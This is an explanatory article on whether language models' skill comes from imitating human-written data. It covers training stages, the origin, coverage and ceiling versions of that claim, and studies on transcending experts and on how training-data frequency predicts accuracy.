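# Imitation of human data as an explanation of rapid progress in language models

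## The claim and the training stages it refers to

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text in units called tokens, usually words or parts of words. Chatbots and coding agents run on these models. Around 2021, the best models still got most grade-school word problems wrong. In July 2025, experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school pupils, and in 2026 models settled conjectures that professional mathematicians had left open.

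The imitation explanation of rapid progress in language models is that they owe most of their skill to copying patterns in human-made data, so they are good at a task roughly to the extent that the data covers it. Humans had already written down much of what they know how to do, in textbooks, proofs, forum answers and source code, and a system that learns to reproduce such text can pick up the skill in it without discovering anything for itself. People can accept this explanation and still disagree about what next year's models will be able to do, because it combines several claims. Separating them takes some knowledge of how developers make a model, since they use human data at some stages and something quite different at others.

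### From raw text to a working model

Pretraining is the first stage and uses by far the most data. The model reads a very large body of text and, at every position, assigns probabilities to the tokens that might come next. The training procedure then nudges the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the procedure maximises the average, over all the texts $x$, of

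$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A model that gave the true next token a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 at that position. If it gave that token only 0.01, it scores −4.6. Nothing in the formula rewards truth or usefulness. The target is whatever somebody happened to write.

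This stage produces a base model. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the reasoning model of that name, describes an unusually clear example of one trained on human data. Microsoft pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news, used no text generated by language models, and tried to filter out any that had got into its sources. Many other developers mix in synthetic data, meaning text produced by models or programs, which makes it less clear whom their models are imitating.

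A middle stage, called mid-training, has become common. It still uses next-token prediction, but on a more selective mix of mathematics, science and code. Microsoft used 3.55 trillion tokens for it. The model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model with published training data, used 100 billion, after up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), mid-training is meant less to add knowledge than to instil habits that later training can strengthen, such as checking a step, backtracking, or breaking a problem into parts.

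Supervised fine-tuning follows. Its examples pair a prompt with a good answer, often written by an expert or another model, and the objective is the formula above with the sum running only over the tokens of the answer. The model is therefore still learning by imitation, but from a smaller and better-chosen set of texts. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of coding models, refers to the stages before reinforcement learning as "imitation learning". The model need not be imitating a person at this stage. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes running multi-step coding tasks inside a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, and recording every edit, tool call and test result. The new model then learned from these recordings of a machine's trial and error.

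Many developers also train the model to give answers that people rate highly, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method has more to do with people's preferences than with the model's competence, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, notes that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip it.

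Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) changes where the text comes from. The model gets a problem and writes its own attempt, and a program checks the result, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final answer with the known one. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

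which is the average reward $r$ over attempts $y$ that the model itself produces for problem $x$. In the earlier stages $y$ came out of a dataset. People still supply the problems and the means of checking, but they don't have to supply a worked solution. In the training that *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes, every problem at this stage had an automatic check of correctness, so the developers needed no second model to judge quality.

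Microsoft's model learned to reason at this stage with no earlier exposure to reasoning traces, the long written workings that reasoning models produce. But it had already trained on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text, which included examples of reasoning, since books and academic papers are full of arguments set out step by step.

*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists the later training data of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3: 939,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 29,900 for RLVR. The RLVR figure somewhat understates the size of that stage, since a model usually makes several attempts at each problem. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". This is almost self-evident for a single training step. How much it limits training over thousands of steps is much less obvious, because each step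 changes which attempts the model makes next.

Training then stops, and in ordinary use the weights stay fixed. Two more things affect what the model achieves. First, it can write text for its own use, called a chain of thought, before it answers, which lets it use more inference compute (computation at the time of use) on the problem. Second, the harness can let it run code, search files, keep notes and try again. This gives the model new information about the task, such as an error message or a failed test, that no training corpus could have contained.

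### Three claims under one name

People who say that models "just imitate" may mean any of three things.

The origin claim is that most of what a model knows and can do comes from human-made data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, supports this claim, arguing that RLVR matters a great deal in practice but that imitation learning contributed far more to the finished model.

The coverage claim holds that a model's skill at a particular task follows the amount of data about that task or close relatives of it. In Tom Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a model succeeds "if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks". Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* (2025) describes competence as limited to problems whose solutions are in the data and problems very similar to them. Another essay makes a milder claim. Its author considers it a serious possibility, but not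 an established fact, that language models have mostly crystallized intelligence, the psychologists' term for learned patterns as opposed to the ability to work out something new.

The ceiling claim is that imitation cannot get a model past human level. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has described a possible plateau of this kind, in which imitation gets AI systems close to human intelligence and they stay near it until somebody finds the missing ingredients.

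None of these claims implies either of the others. Suppose a model learns the method of carrying digits from many worked additions. It can then add numbers that nobody ever wrote down. Everything it knows about addition came from people, but its skill at a given sum does not depend on how often that sum appeared, so the origin claim holds and the coverage claim fails. If a developer instead trains a model only on chess games that programs played against each other, its skill may follow the amount of data very closely even though hardly any of the data is human.

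The ceiling claim is also independent of the other two. A perfect imitation of a competent engineer would handle unfamiliar problems about as well as the engineer does, and never better, so its ability would have a ceiling without depending on coverage. A model that had learned medicine from some authors and statistics from others might connect the two in a way that none of those authors could, and human data would then be the origin of a more-than-human skill. The ceiling claim could be true even if reinforcement learning supplied most of a model's ability, because the claim is about the limits of imitation, not of finished models.

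In the imitation explanation as stated at the start, the coverage claim is meant to follow from the origin claim. The addition example shows that it doesn't follow automatically. Whether it does depends on how narrowly models generalise from their training text.

### Explaining a level and explaining a change

Even taken alone, the origin claim is ambiguous, because "most" could refer to a model's present ability or to its latest improvement, and the two can have different sources. If a pianist practises for ten years and then gets over stage fright in a month, the concerts improve enormously in that month, although nearly all of the playing ability comes from the ten years. People arguing about language models often switch between explaining a model's performance and explaining its improvement.

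Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* that AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was mainly a gain in reliability. Earlier systems could already solve easy-to-medium competition problems. The new ones did so more dependably, but they failed the one very hard problem on the exam. Epoch AI allowed that the models might also have had new capabilities that the exam couldn't reveal. If its reading is right, most of the improvement came from better use of older knowledge.

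Knowledge and execution also multiply, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it knows the right method and carries it out without error, and that the two are independent. Its success rate is then the product of the two probabilities. Suppose both probabilities start at 0.2, and training raises first one and then the other to 0.8.

| Stage | Knows the method | Executes it reliably | Success rate |
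|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| After training that adds knowledge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| After training that adds reliability | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The split of the gain between knowledge and reliability depends on which improved first. Both factors quadrupled, but knowledge came first and added 12 percentage points, while reliability came second and added 48, four fifths of the gain. In the reverse order, reliability would have added 12 points and knowledge 48. Removing either improvement from the finished model lowers success from 0.64 to 0.16, a loss of three quarters. These losses can't be read as shares of the total either, because together they exceed 100%.

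Measuring gains as multiples instead of percentage points does give a stable answer here, with half the credit going to each factor whatever the order. But a network with random weights has practically no ability, so the step from there to 0.8 is a huge multiple, and pretraining gets nearly all of the credit. Someone who says that imitation accounts for 99 per cent of a model's ability and someone who says that reinforcement learning produced most of the recent gains may be looking at the same facts.

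Experiments also show this interaction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites the OctoThinker study, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen models and failed entirely on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training: the Qwen models already showed some self-correction, which reinforcement learning could then reward. So how much reinforcement learning contributes depends on what the model has already learned through imitation.

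Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a more careful way to ask where a skill comes from. The hypothesis in their title is that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training merely brings it to the surface. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, written $C(T_\delta)$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance. Then they let the program use the weights $\theta$ of a trained model, which gives a second and usually much smaller length, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The information that the model holds about the task is the difference:

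$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that work, which give upper limits on the second length. They tested three open models with 3 to 32 billion weights on school mathematics, translation and instruction following. On some of these tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small photograph, was enough for strong performance. Pretrained models could reach that performance, but getting the most out of them typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training, meaning all training after the base model, reduced the necessary length by several orders of magnitude.

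This evidence suggests that pretraining put the skill within reach and later training made it easy to elicit, which favours the origin claim for tasks of this kind. Later training may still have been important, because the measure counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A few kilobytes can be decisive and take a great deal of work to find. The tasks are also very different from research mathematics.

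### What would count against each claim

The origin claim would be in doubt if models gained abilities in reinforcement learning that their base models did not show even in thousands of attempts. A strong general model trained on very little human text would be even stronger evidence against it. Board games already have an equivalent in AlphaZero, which reached superhuman chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from.

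The coverage claim would be in doubt if models showed high skill where relevant data is scarce, showed low skill where it is plentiful, or gained nothing from extra data. This is hard to test because the claim depends on what counts as "similar" data. When a model does well at an unusual task, a defender can always suppose that the training data contained something like it, and outsiders can rarely inspect the leading models' data. Cunningham's version is somewhat looser, since it also allows a model to succeed at a rare task that breaks down into common ones. Ruthenis attributes much of the apparent generalisation to people's poor grasp of which solutions the data contains. That may well be correct, but used freely, this explanation protects the claim from almost any result. A fair test has to fix the measure of similarity before anyone sees the scores. Ruthenis did name one outcome in advance,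 writing in March 2025 that if mathematics were solved, this might invalidate the rest of the essay's predictions.

To refute the ceiling claim, a model would have to learn by imitation alone and still outperform the best of the people it copied in more than speed. This is a narrower test than the claim usually gets. A model that outdoes every expert after heavy reinforcement learning, with a harness and thousands of attempts, refutes the idea that language models stop at human level, but not the claim about imitation, because it didn't rely on imitation alone.

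## How predicting human text produces skill, and whether it stops at human level

Pretraining raises the average log-probability that a model gives to the next token. Developers usually flip the sign and call the result the loss, which training then pushes down. A little algebra shows where this takes the model. Fix one context, meaning everything the model has read so far, and let $p(y)$ be the share of writers who continue it with token $y$. If the model gives that token probability $q(y)$, its average loss in this context is the cross-entropy

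$$H(p,q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log q(y) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)}_{H(p)} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The first term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the data. It measures how much the writers vary, and no change to the model can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers'. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match exactly. Training can therefore only bring $q$ closer to $p$.

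Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", nine writers in ten put Canberra and one in ten puts Sydney. A model that reproduces this split has a loss of 0.33, which is the entropy of the split. A model that gives the two cities equal chances has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.47, which is worse than the first model's loss even though it gives the right answer a higher probability.

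No real model matches $p$ exactly. A model has too few weights to store its training text, and most long contexts occur only once, so it has to infer likely continuations from similar contexts. Whenever a method, such as carrying digits in addition, predicts text better than stored examples do, training pushes the model towards that method, which is how the model gains skill.

### Prediction becomes behaviour

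Running the model means drawing a token from $q$, adding it to the text and repeating. The model's predictions therefore determine what it writes, so if it gives Canberra a probability of 0.9, it writes Canberra nine times in ten. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that nothing like it happens in people.

A base model outputs the text it predicts, without a separate step of deciding whether to imitate it. People do have that step. Someone who hears a colleague say that the office is haunted learns that the colleague says so, but still has to decide whether to repeat it. The brain predicts sounds and images but acts by sending commands to muscles, and there is no simple translation from one to the other. According to Byrnes, people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not. A teenager may take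 up skateboarding because an admired friend does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that prediction doesn't set AI apart, because people also make predictions, about their next sense data. This is compatible with Byrnes's point that a person's predictions, unlike a model's, don't automatically become what the person says.

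The model learns mistakes along with everything else, because it has no general tendency to reject what is false. It can learn which kinds of writers make which mistakes, so that it writes like an astrologer when given text from an astrology forum but not when given text from an observatory. The advantage of learning this way is that the model can pick up a skill from text alone, without a motive, teacher or reward.

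### Copying the results of other people's work

The advantage of copying over discovering is easiest to see in a proof. If a proof takes twenty steps and there are ten plausible moves at each one, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, and a learner who finds out only at the end whether an attempt worked will almost never get useful feedback. A published proof contains one sequence that works, which someone else has already found, sometimes after years of work. Next-token training corrects the model at every token of that sequence.

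In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Berkeley professor Sergey Levine builds on this difference to suggest that language models might have got their abilities by observing minds instead of the world. On this view, pretraining is a very roundabout way of scanning human brains, with text as the scanner's output, and the result is a rough copy of how people think. This would be another explanation for how models with a simple learning algorithm end up with many of the mind's abilities. Scientists often prefer a simple theory that explains a lot, so they might otherwise infer that the mind learns by a similar algorithm.

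If that is right, the success of language models is weak evidence that the same algorithm could learn from raw experience, where no one has already done the thinking. Levine offers this idea as a possibility. It would be hard to test directly, because nearly all text mixes facts about the world with traces of the author's reasoning.

### Kosoy's plateau

Kosoy's argument for a possible plateau near human level starts from a more theoretical reason why copying a person might be easier than learning the world. In learning theory, a problem is realizable if the true answer is among the hypotheses the algorithm can represent. Learning the world is nowhere near realizable for any computer, because the world contains that computer and every other computer. A human mind is much smaller, and a learner with enough computing power could represent one, or at least a good approximation.

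An algorithm that works well only on realizable problems would fail if it had to learn the world directly, but it could learn to imitate a person. People can reason about a world that is too big for them to model, and the imitation would gain this ability even though the algorithm lacked it. AI could therefore reach the plateau while its designers were still missing some of the ideas needed for general intelligence. Automation would be well under way during this period, and the systems might still outperform people by running faster, making fewer random errors, or always performing like a person on a good day.

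Replies to Kosoy discussed how long such a plateau could last, focusing mainly on how fast the imitators could run. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has the hardware to train the first human-level imitator can probably run it faster than a human thinks. Fast imitators could then do the research needed to get past the plateau. Kosoy agreed that the plateau might be rather short, although using imitators to speed up progress could still take years.

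A commenter also proposed amplification, in which many copies of a model work together for a long time and a new model is then trained to produce directly what the group produced. Kosoy answered that this training might fail because a group of minds deliberating at length is much more complex than one mind. The new model may be unable to represent the group, and the reason for expecting imitation to be easy no longer applies.

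The same commenter thought the real obstacle was the data. Ordinary text shows conclusions and leaves out most of the slow thinking behind them, so models could write better training text with the thinking spelled out. Kosoy replied that an imitator of such text can't tell the steps that advance the argument from incidental choices of wording, and has to learn both. There might also be too few examples, since far fewer people are competent at AI research than at ordinary office work, and imitating long stretches of coherent thought may take more data than imitating short ones.

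The exchange used GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, as its benchmark. Developers have since done something similar to what the commenter wanted by training models on long written reasoning. But much of that reasoning comes from models, and developers use an automatic check to select the successful attempts. This answers Kosoy's objection about irrelevant steps only by adding a test of success, which pure imitation doesn't have.

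### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Kosoy treats text as the output of human minds, but text also records things outside them. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) uses this to argue that nothing about the training task limits a model to human-level skill.

One example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The person writing the page only has to choose two primes and multiply them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which is extremely hard for large numbers. The product determines the factors, so in the formula above the entropy of those tokens is close to zero and practically all of the loss is KL divergence. The model could keep reducing this loss long after it had become better at factoring than any human. Similarly, researchers write the results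 section of a scientific paper after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method.

Another writer makes the same argument with chess engines, which play far better than any person. People have posted many of these engines' games online, and a model would need superhuman chess skill to predict the moves well, even though humans supplied the text.

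Predicting human text can take more than human ability, even when the text contains mistakes. To predict exactly which arithmetic slip a student will make, a model needs a detailed understanding of the student, though the student makes the slip effortlessly. A model must also use a fixed amount of computation per token to predict passages that people spent hours writing.

Commenters on the essay accepted that predicting human text has no ceiling at human level, but some thought Yudkowsky had drawn too much from this, since the title makes a claim about what the models are, while the argument is about what they are trained to do. The essay's claim that the task is "harder than being an actual human" is also not very informative, because people face plenty of tasks with no upper limit too, such as predicting the signals from their own retinas. Defenders answered that Yudkowsky only meant to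 refute the common but mistaken belief that a model can gain nothing by improving beyond the people who wrote its training text. The argument succeeds on that narrower point, but it doesn't show how far a given network will get, and Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to factor large numbers.

Predicting text well is also different from answering well. Yudkowsky compares a predictor to an actress who plays a person so accurately that she gets that person's errors right, though she need not be error-prone herself. The audience still sees the errors, and in the same way, a superhuman predictor given a mediocre essay will continue it with mediocre writing, because that is what is likely to come next.

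*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives an example in which the wording of a prompt determines whether a model uses knowledge stored in its weights. Suppose a model has learned from astronomical records a regularity that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give the astronomers' answer, since that is how people answer such questions. But if given the opening words of an observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should use the regularity and give a more accurate position.

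### When an imitator does better than its sources

Cunningham also built a small mathematical model of the conditions under which an imitator beats the people it learned from. A question is a list of attributes, each either +1 or −1, and its true answer is the sum of the attributes multiplied by hidden weights:

$$a = q_1w_1 + q_2w_2 + q_3w_3$$

People estimate the weights from the true answers to a few questions. They write down questions and answers, and a computer makes its own estimate from these.

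The true weights are 5, 2 and 1. Anna has seen the answers to (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), which are 8 and 4. From the difference, she can work out that the second weight is 2, but she can't separate the first weight from the third. Ben has seen the answers to (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), which are 8 and 6, so he knows that the third weight is 1 but can't separate the other two. Each splits the remaining total evenly between the two weights they can't separate, as Cunningham's assumptions imply. The last two columns show a computer trained only on what Anna and Ben observed, and one trained on their guesses about every possible question.

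| Question | Truth | Anna | Ben | Trained on observations | Trained on all guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −1.5 |

The first computer matches Anna on the question where she is the expert and Ben on the question where he is. It also gets the last question right, which neither of them can. Under Cunningham's conjecture, the second computer ends up with the average of their two estimates, so it does worse than Anna on her question and worse than Ben on his. Each person knows the same things in both cases, and the difference is whether they stick to what they know when they write.

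Cunningham calls the two advantages in this example specialization and interpolation, and lists three more. An imitator can average out noise. It can have better priors, built-in assumptions that lead it to a pattern people would miss, as in the Venus example. And it can use tacit knowledge, which people apply but can't explain.

How impressive it is for an imitator to outperform humans depends on the standard of comparison. Cunningham thinks an imitator can easily beat the average person, the average of everyone's answers, and the best individual by removing noise and combining specialists' knowledge. The hardest standard is the best person on each question, and beating that takes interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023, Cunningham could not think of a clear-cut question that a language model could answer but no human could.

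The model also predicts failures. If people write down only part of what they have seen, the computer will generally do worse than those people on whatever they left out. If the people who write most about a subject know least about it, the computer will learn mostly from them. Cunningham adds a problem that is not in the model. In a task with many steps, a small error can put an imitator in a situation that no expert in its data faced, where it is more likely to make another error.

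### Averaging out mistakes

The advantage with the best experimental evidence is reducing noise, which depends on how the program picks tokens from the model's predictions. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls this choice. The program raises every probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and as $\tau$ approaches zero the program nearly always picks the most likely token.

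Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that in a simple setting this makes all the difference. They suppose that $k$ experts answer the same kinds of question equally often and that the model learns their combined answers perfectly. Its predictions are then the average of the experts' own distributions. If $R$ is the average score that a set of answers earns, a model sampled at temperature 1 scores

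$$R(\text{model}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

because an average can't exceed its largest member. So the plain imitator never beats the best expert. At a low temperature the model gives the commonest answer instead, which amounts to a majority vote.

The most common answer among a group of experts can be right much more often than any one expert. Suppose each expert is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often the most common answer is right, first when there is only one possible wrong answer, and then when errors are spread evenly over four.

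| Experts | One possible wrong answer | Four possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 84% |
| 25 | 85% | over 99% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99% |

Voting helps when the experts' errors are scattered, because a single wrong answer then rarely gets enough votes to beat the right one. But if the experts share their misconceptions, so that they all get the same 60% of questions right and give the same wrong answer to each of the others, the vote will be right 60% of the time however many experts take part.

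Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models of 50 million weights on human games from the website Lichess, written out as text, and limited each model's training data to players below a certain rating. They gave the models neither the board nor the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of strength. At a sampling temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to take about 95% of the game points. At higher temperatures the models' advantage over the players they were trained on disappeared.

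The gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by over 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that the errors are scattered. Weak players often play reasonable moves until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so lowering the temperature, which acts like a vote among the players, removes the blunders.

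A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because better players make more similar choices. In positions that came up more than 100 times, they found less variety of moves in the data with the higher rating limits. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they had to leave out most positions from the middle of a game, which occur only once. It also suggests that averaging helps less when the source players are better. Lichess gives new players a rating of 1500, so the first two models had surpassed the players they were trained on but not people in general. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

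### Combining what different people know

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the other ways a model can surpass its sources. They took a large network of facts about people, places and occupations, replaced the names with fictional ones, and simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about others. They then trained small language models on short paragraphs written by these experts.

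Averaging worked even with experts who knew little. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model got over 80% right. Most of the experts' answers were wrong, but the correct answer was still more common than any single wrong one.

Real people often have the same misconceptions, so the researchers also tested specialists who were more likely to write about what they knew. With enough specialists, the model came close to perfect accuracy, even though each specialist knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. It did better the more strictly they kept to their subjects. In this setting, a model can beat every individual even at temperature 1. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other's, and each writes only about their own. On a test covering both fields equally, each would score 70%, while a model that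 simply imitates their writing would score 90%.

The hardest test required combining two facts that no single expert had. For example, one expert might know who employs a certain woman, another might know which country that employer is in, and the model had to name the country. Its training data included 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge, and it had learned nearly all of the single facts. Still, it answered only 34% of the questions correctly, against 20% for a shortcut based on which answers are common. Rewording the training paragraphs in more varied ways raised the score to 37%.

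When the model could write out the intermediate step, it scored over 60%. Once it had written the employer's name, it needed only one more fact, which one of the experts knew. So Abreu and colleagues found that a model can learn to combine separate pieces of knowledge by imitation, but does so unreliably unless it can write out the intermediate steps. Their models were small by current standards, with a billion weights in the two-step test, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's systems would perform. They also note that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", which means finding a method that none of the sources had.

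### What imitation can reach without help

Averaging and breadth need only imitation and a rule for choosing tokens, and speed needs only fast hardware. The weaker chess models learned only from human moves and outplayed everyone in their data, so the ceiling claim is false if it means that an imitator can never beat the best person it copied. A more defensible version puts the ceiling at the combined knowledge of those people, without their individual mistakes. That is well above any one person, since nobody is a good doctor, lawyer and Catalan translator at once, and combining facts from different people can raise it somewhat higher.

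Averaging stops helping when the most common answer is wrong. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, had three open reasoning models answer 150 competition mathematics questions and took the majority vote of 16 responses to each. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was often missing from all 16 responses, so no other way of choosing among them could have found it. Letting the same model reason further seldom changed the answer. A program's output doesn't depend on which answer is most common among people or samples, and running programs corrected more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement tested.

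Turning tacit knowledge into skill also takes more than copying. Most people can recognise a good summary more reliably than they can write one. A model can learn their judgement by imitation, but to get better summaries somebody must then search for text that scores highly by that judgement, or train the model to produce it. Cunningham cites an experiment in which people preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to human-written ones 70% of the time, though it isn't clear that the human writers were aiming for the same thing.

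The largest disagreement is over discoveries that build on earlier ones. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that models that get their ability mainly from imitation will never go far beyond human-made data, whereas humanity invented language, science and industry with no one to copy. In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. The models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, because errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right.

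One commenter objected that people in the box would invent things, so a perfect imitation of them would too, and a model that couldn't would be a bad imitation. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning that happens in between, at least when the subject is missing from the data. The objection is right about a perfect imitator, but it is an open question whether text contains enough about how people learn, as opposed to what they have learned, to train a model that comes close to being one. In some fields a model can do without that information because its ideas can be tested against something other than human opinion. AlphaZero had the result of each game, and a model that does mathematics can have a proof checker.

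## Whether skill at a task follows the amount of training data about it

To test the coverage claim, researchers need a model whose training text is public. They count how often a fact, a number or a type of phrase appears in that text, then check whether the model does better on questions about common items than about rare ones. The method's weakness is that researchers have to choose what to count, and much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from that choice.

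### Numbers and facts

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested arithmetic. Their main model was GPT-J-6B, which has 6 billion weights and learned from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They counted the whole numbers in the Pile and then asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with a few solved examples in the prompt. For each task they measured the gap

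$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most frequent 10\% of numbers} - \text{accuracy on the least frequent 10\%}$$

With two solved examples, the model got 36% of multiplications right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for common numbers than for rare ones. It got 88% of additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile.

Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so part of the gap may reflect difficulty. But 23 and 24 are about equally hard to multiply, and the model's accuracy on them differed by more than 20 points. The gap almost disappeared when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, the model was nearly perfect at this whatever the number. So the same model could depend heavily on frequency in one task and hardly at all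 in another.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Pythia* on a family of models made for this kind of study. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion weights and were all trained on the same text in the same order, with 154 copies of each saved during training. Frequency and accuracy were related only in models with at least 2.8 billion weights, and only after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through. Smaller models mostly failed on common and rare numbers alike. In multiplication, the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers then widened as training continued. A model therefore has to be large enough and trained for long enough to make use of data about a task.

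In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured the amount of training data about a fact by counting documents instead of words. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used software to identify the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are rough. Of 300 supposedly relevant documents that the researchers read, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

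Accuracy still rose sharply with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents were relevant and over 55% when there were 10,000. The difficulty with rare facts was evidently in remembering them, because people who had the relevant passage in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern.

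### What a logarithmic relation implies

BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 points while the number of documents grew a thousandfold, or roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase. If a straight line on a logarithmic scale joins the two results, accuracy in per cent after $n$ relevant documents is

$$A(n) \approx 25 + 10\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{n}{10}\right)$$

The table shows how much more data each further gain needs. The last row extends the line beyond the two results.

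| Relevant documents | Accuracy | Extra documents for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | |
| 100 | 35% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 65% | 90,000 |

Doubling the number of documents adds only 3 points, whatever the starting number. The line can't continue forever, since it would reach 100% at about 300 million documents, but over the range that matters, improving through volume alone takes a great deal more data. Small amounts of well-targeted data can help much more, since adding 90 documents about an obscure subject adds as many points as adding 90,000 about a famous one.

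Collecting more web text is a poor way to add data about rarely mentioned facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that facts covered heavily in one tend to be covered heavily in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A bigger collection therefore tends to add documents about common and rare facts alike. Larger models answer more accurately, but accuracy also grows only logarithmically with model size. By extrapolation, a BLOOM model would have needed over $10^{18}$ weights, several million times as many as it had, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Letting the model look up information was far more promising.

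Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, found the same form of relation in a later model. They asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages at many points during its training. Late in training, the chance of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency (correlation 0.93). For English, a crude rule predicted a correct answer if the two halves of a fact appeared together in at least 108 documents. The rule was right for about 82% of the facts.

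The rule did worse in Catalan, with 63%. The model correctly answered 384 questions about facts that the rule treated as too rare, mostly because it knew them from English. This transfer worked best between languages that share an alphabet, and mainly for facts involving names. The transfer weakens the coverage claim slightly, because a model's skill in Catalan doesn't depend only on Catalan text.

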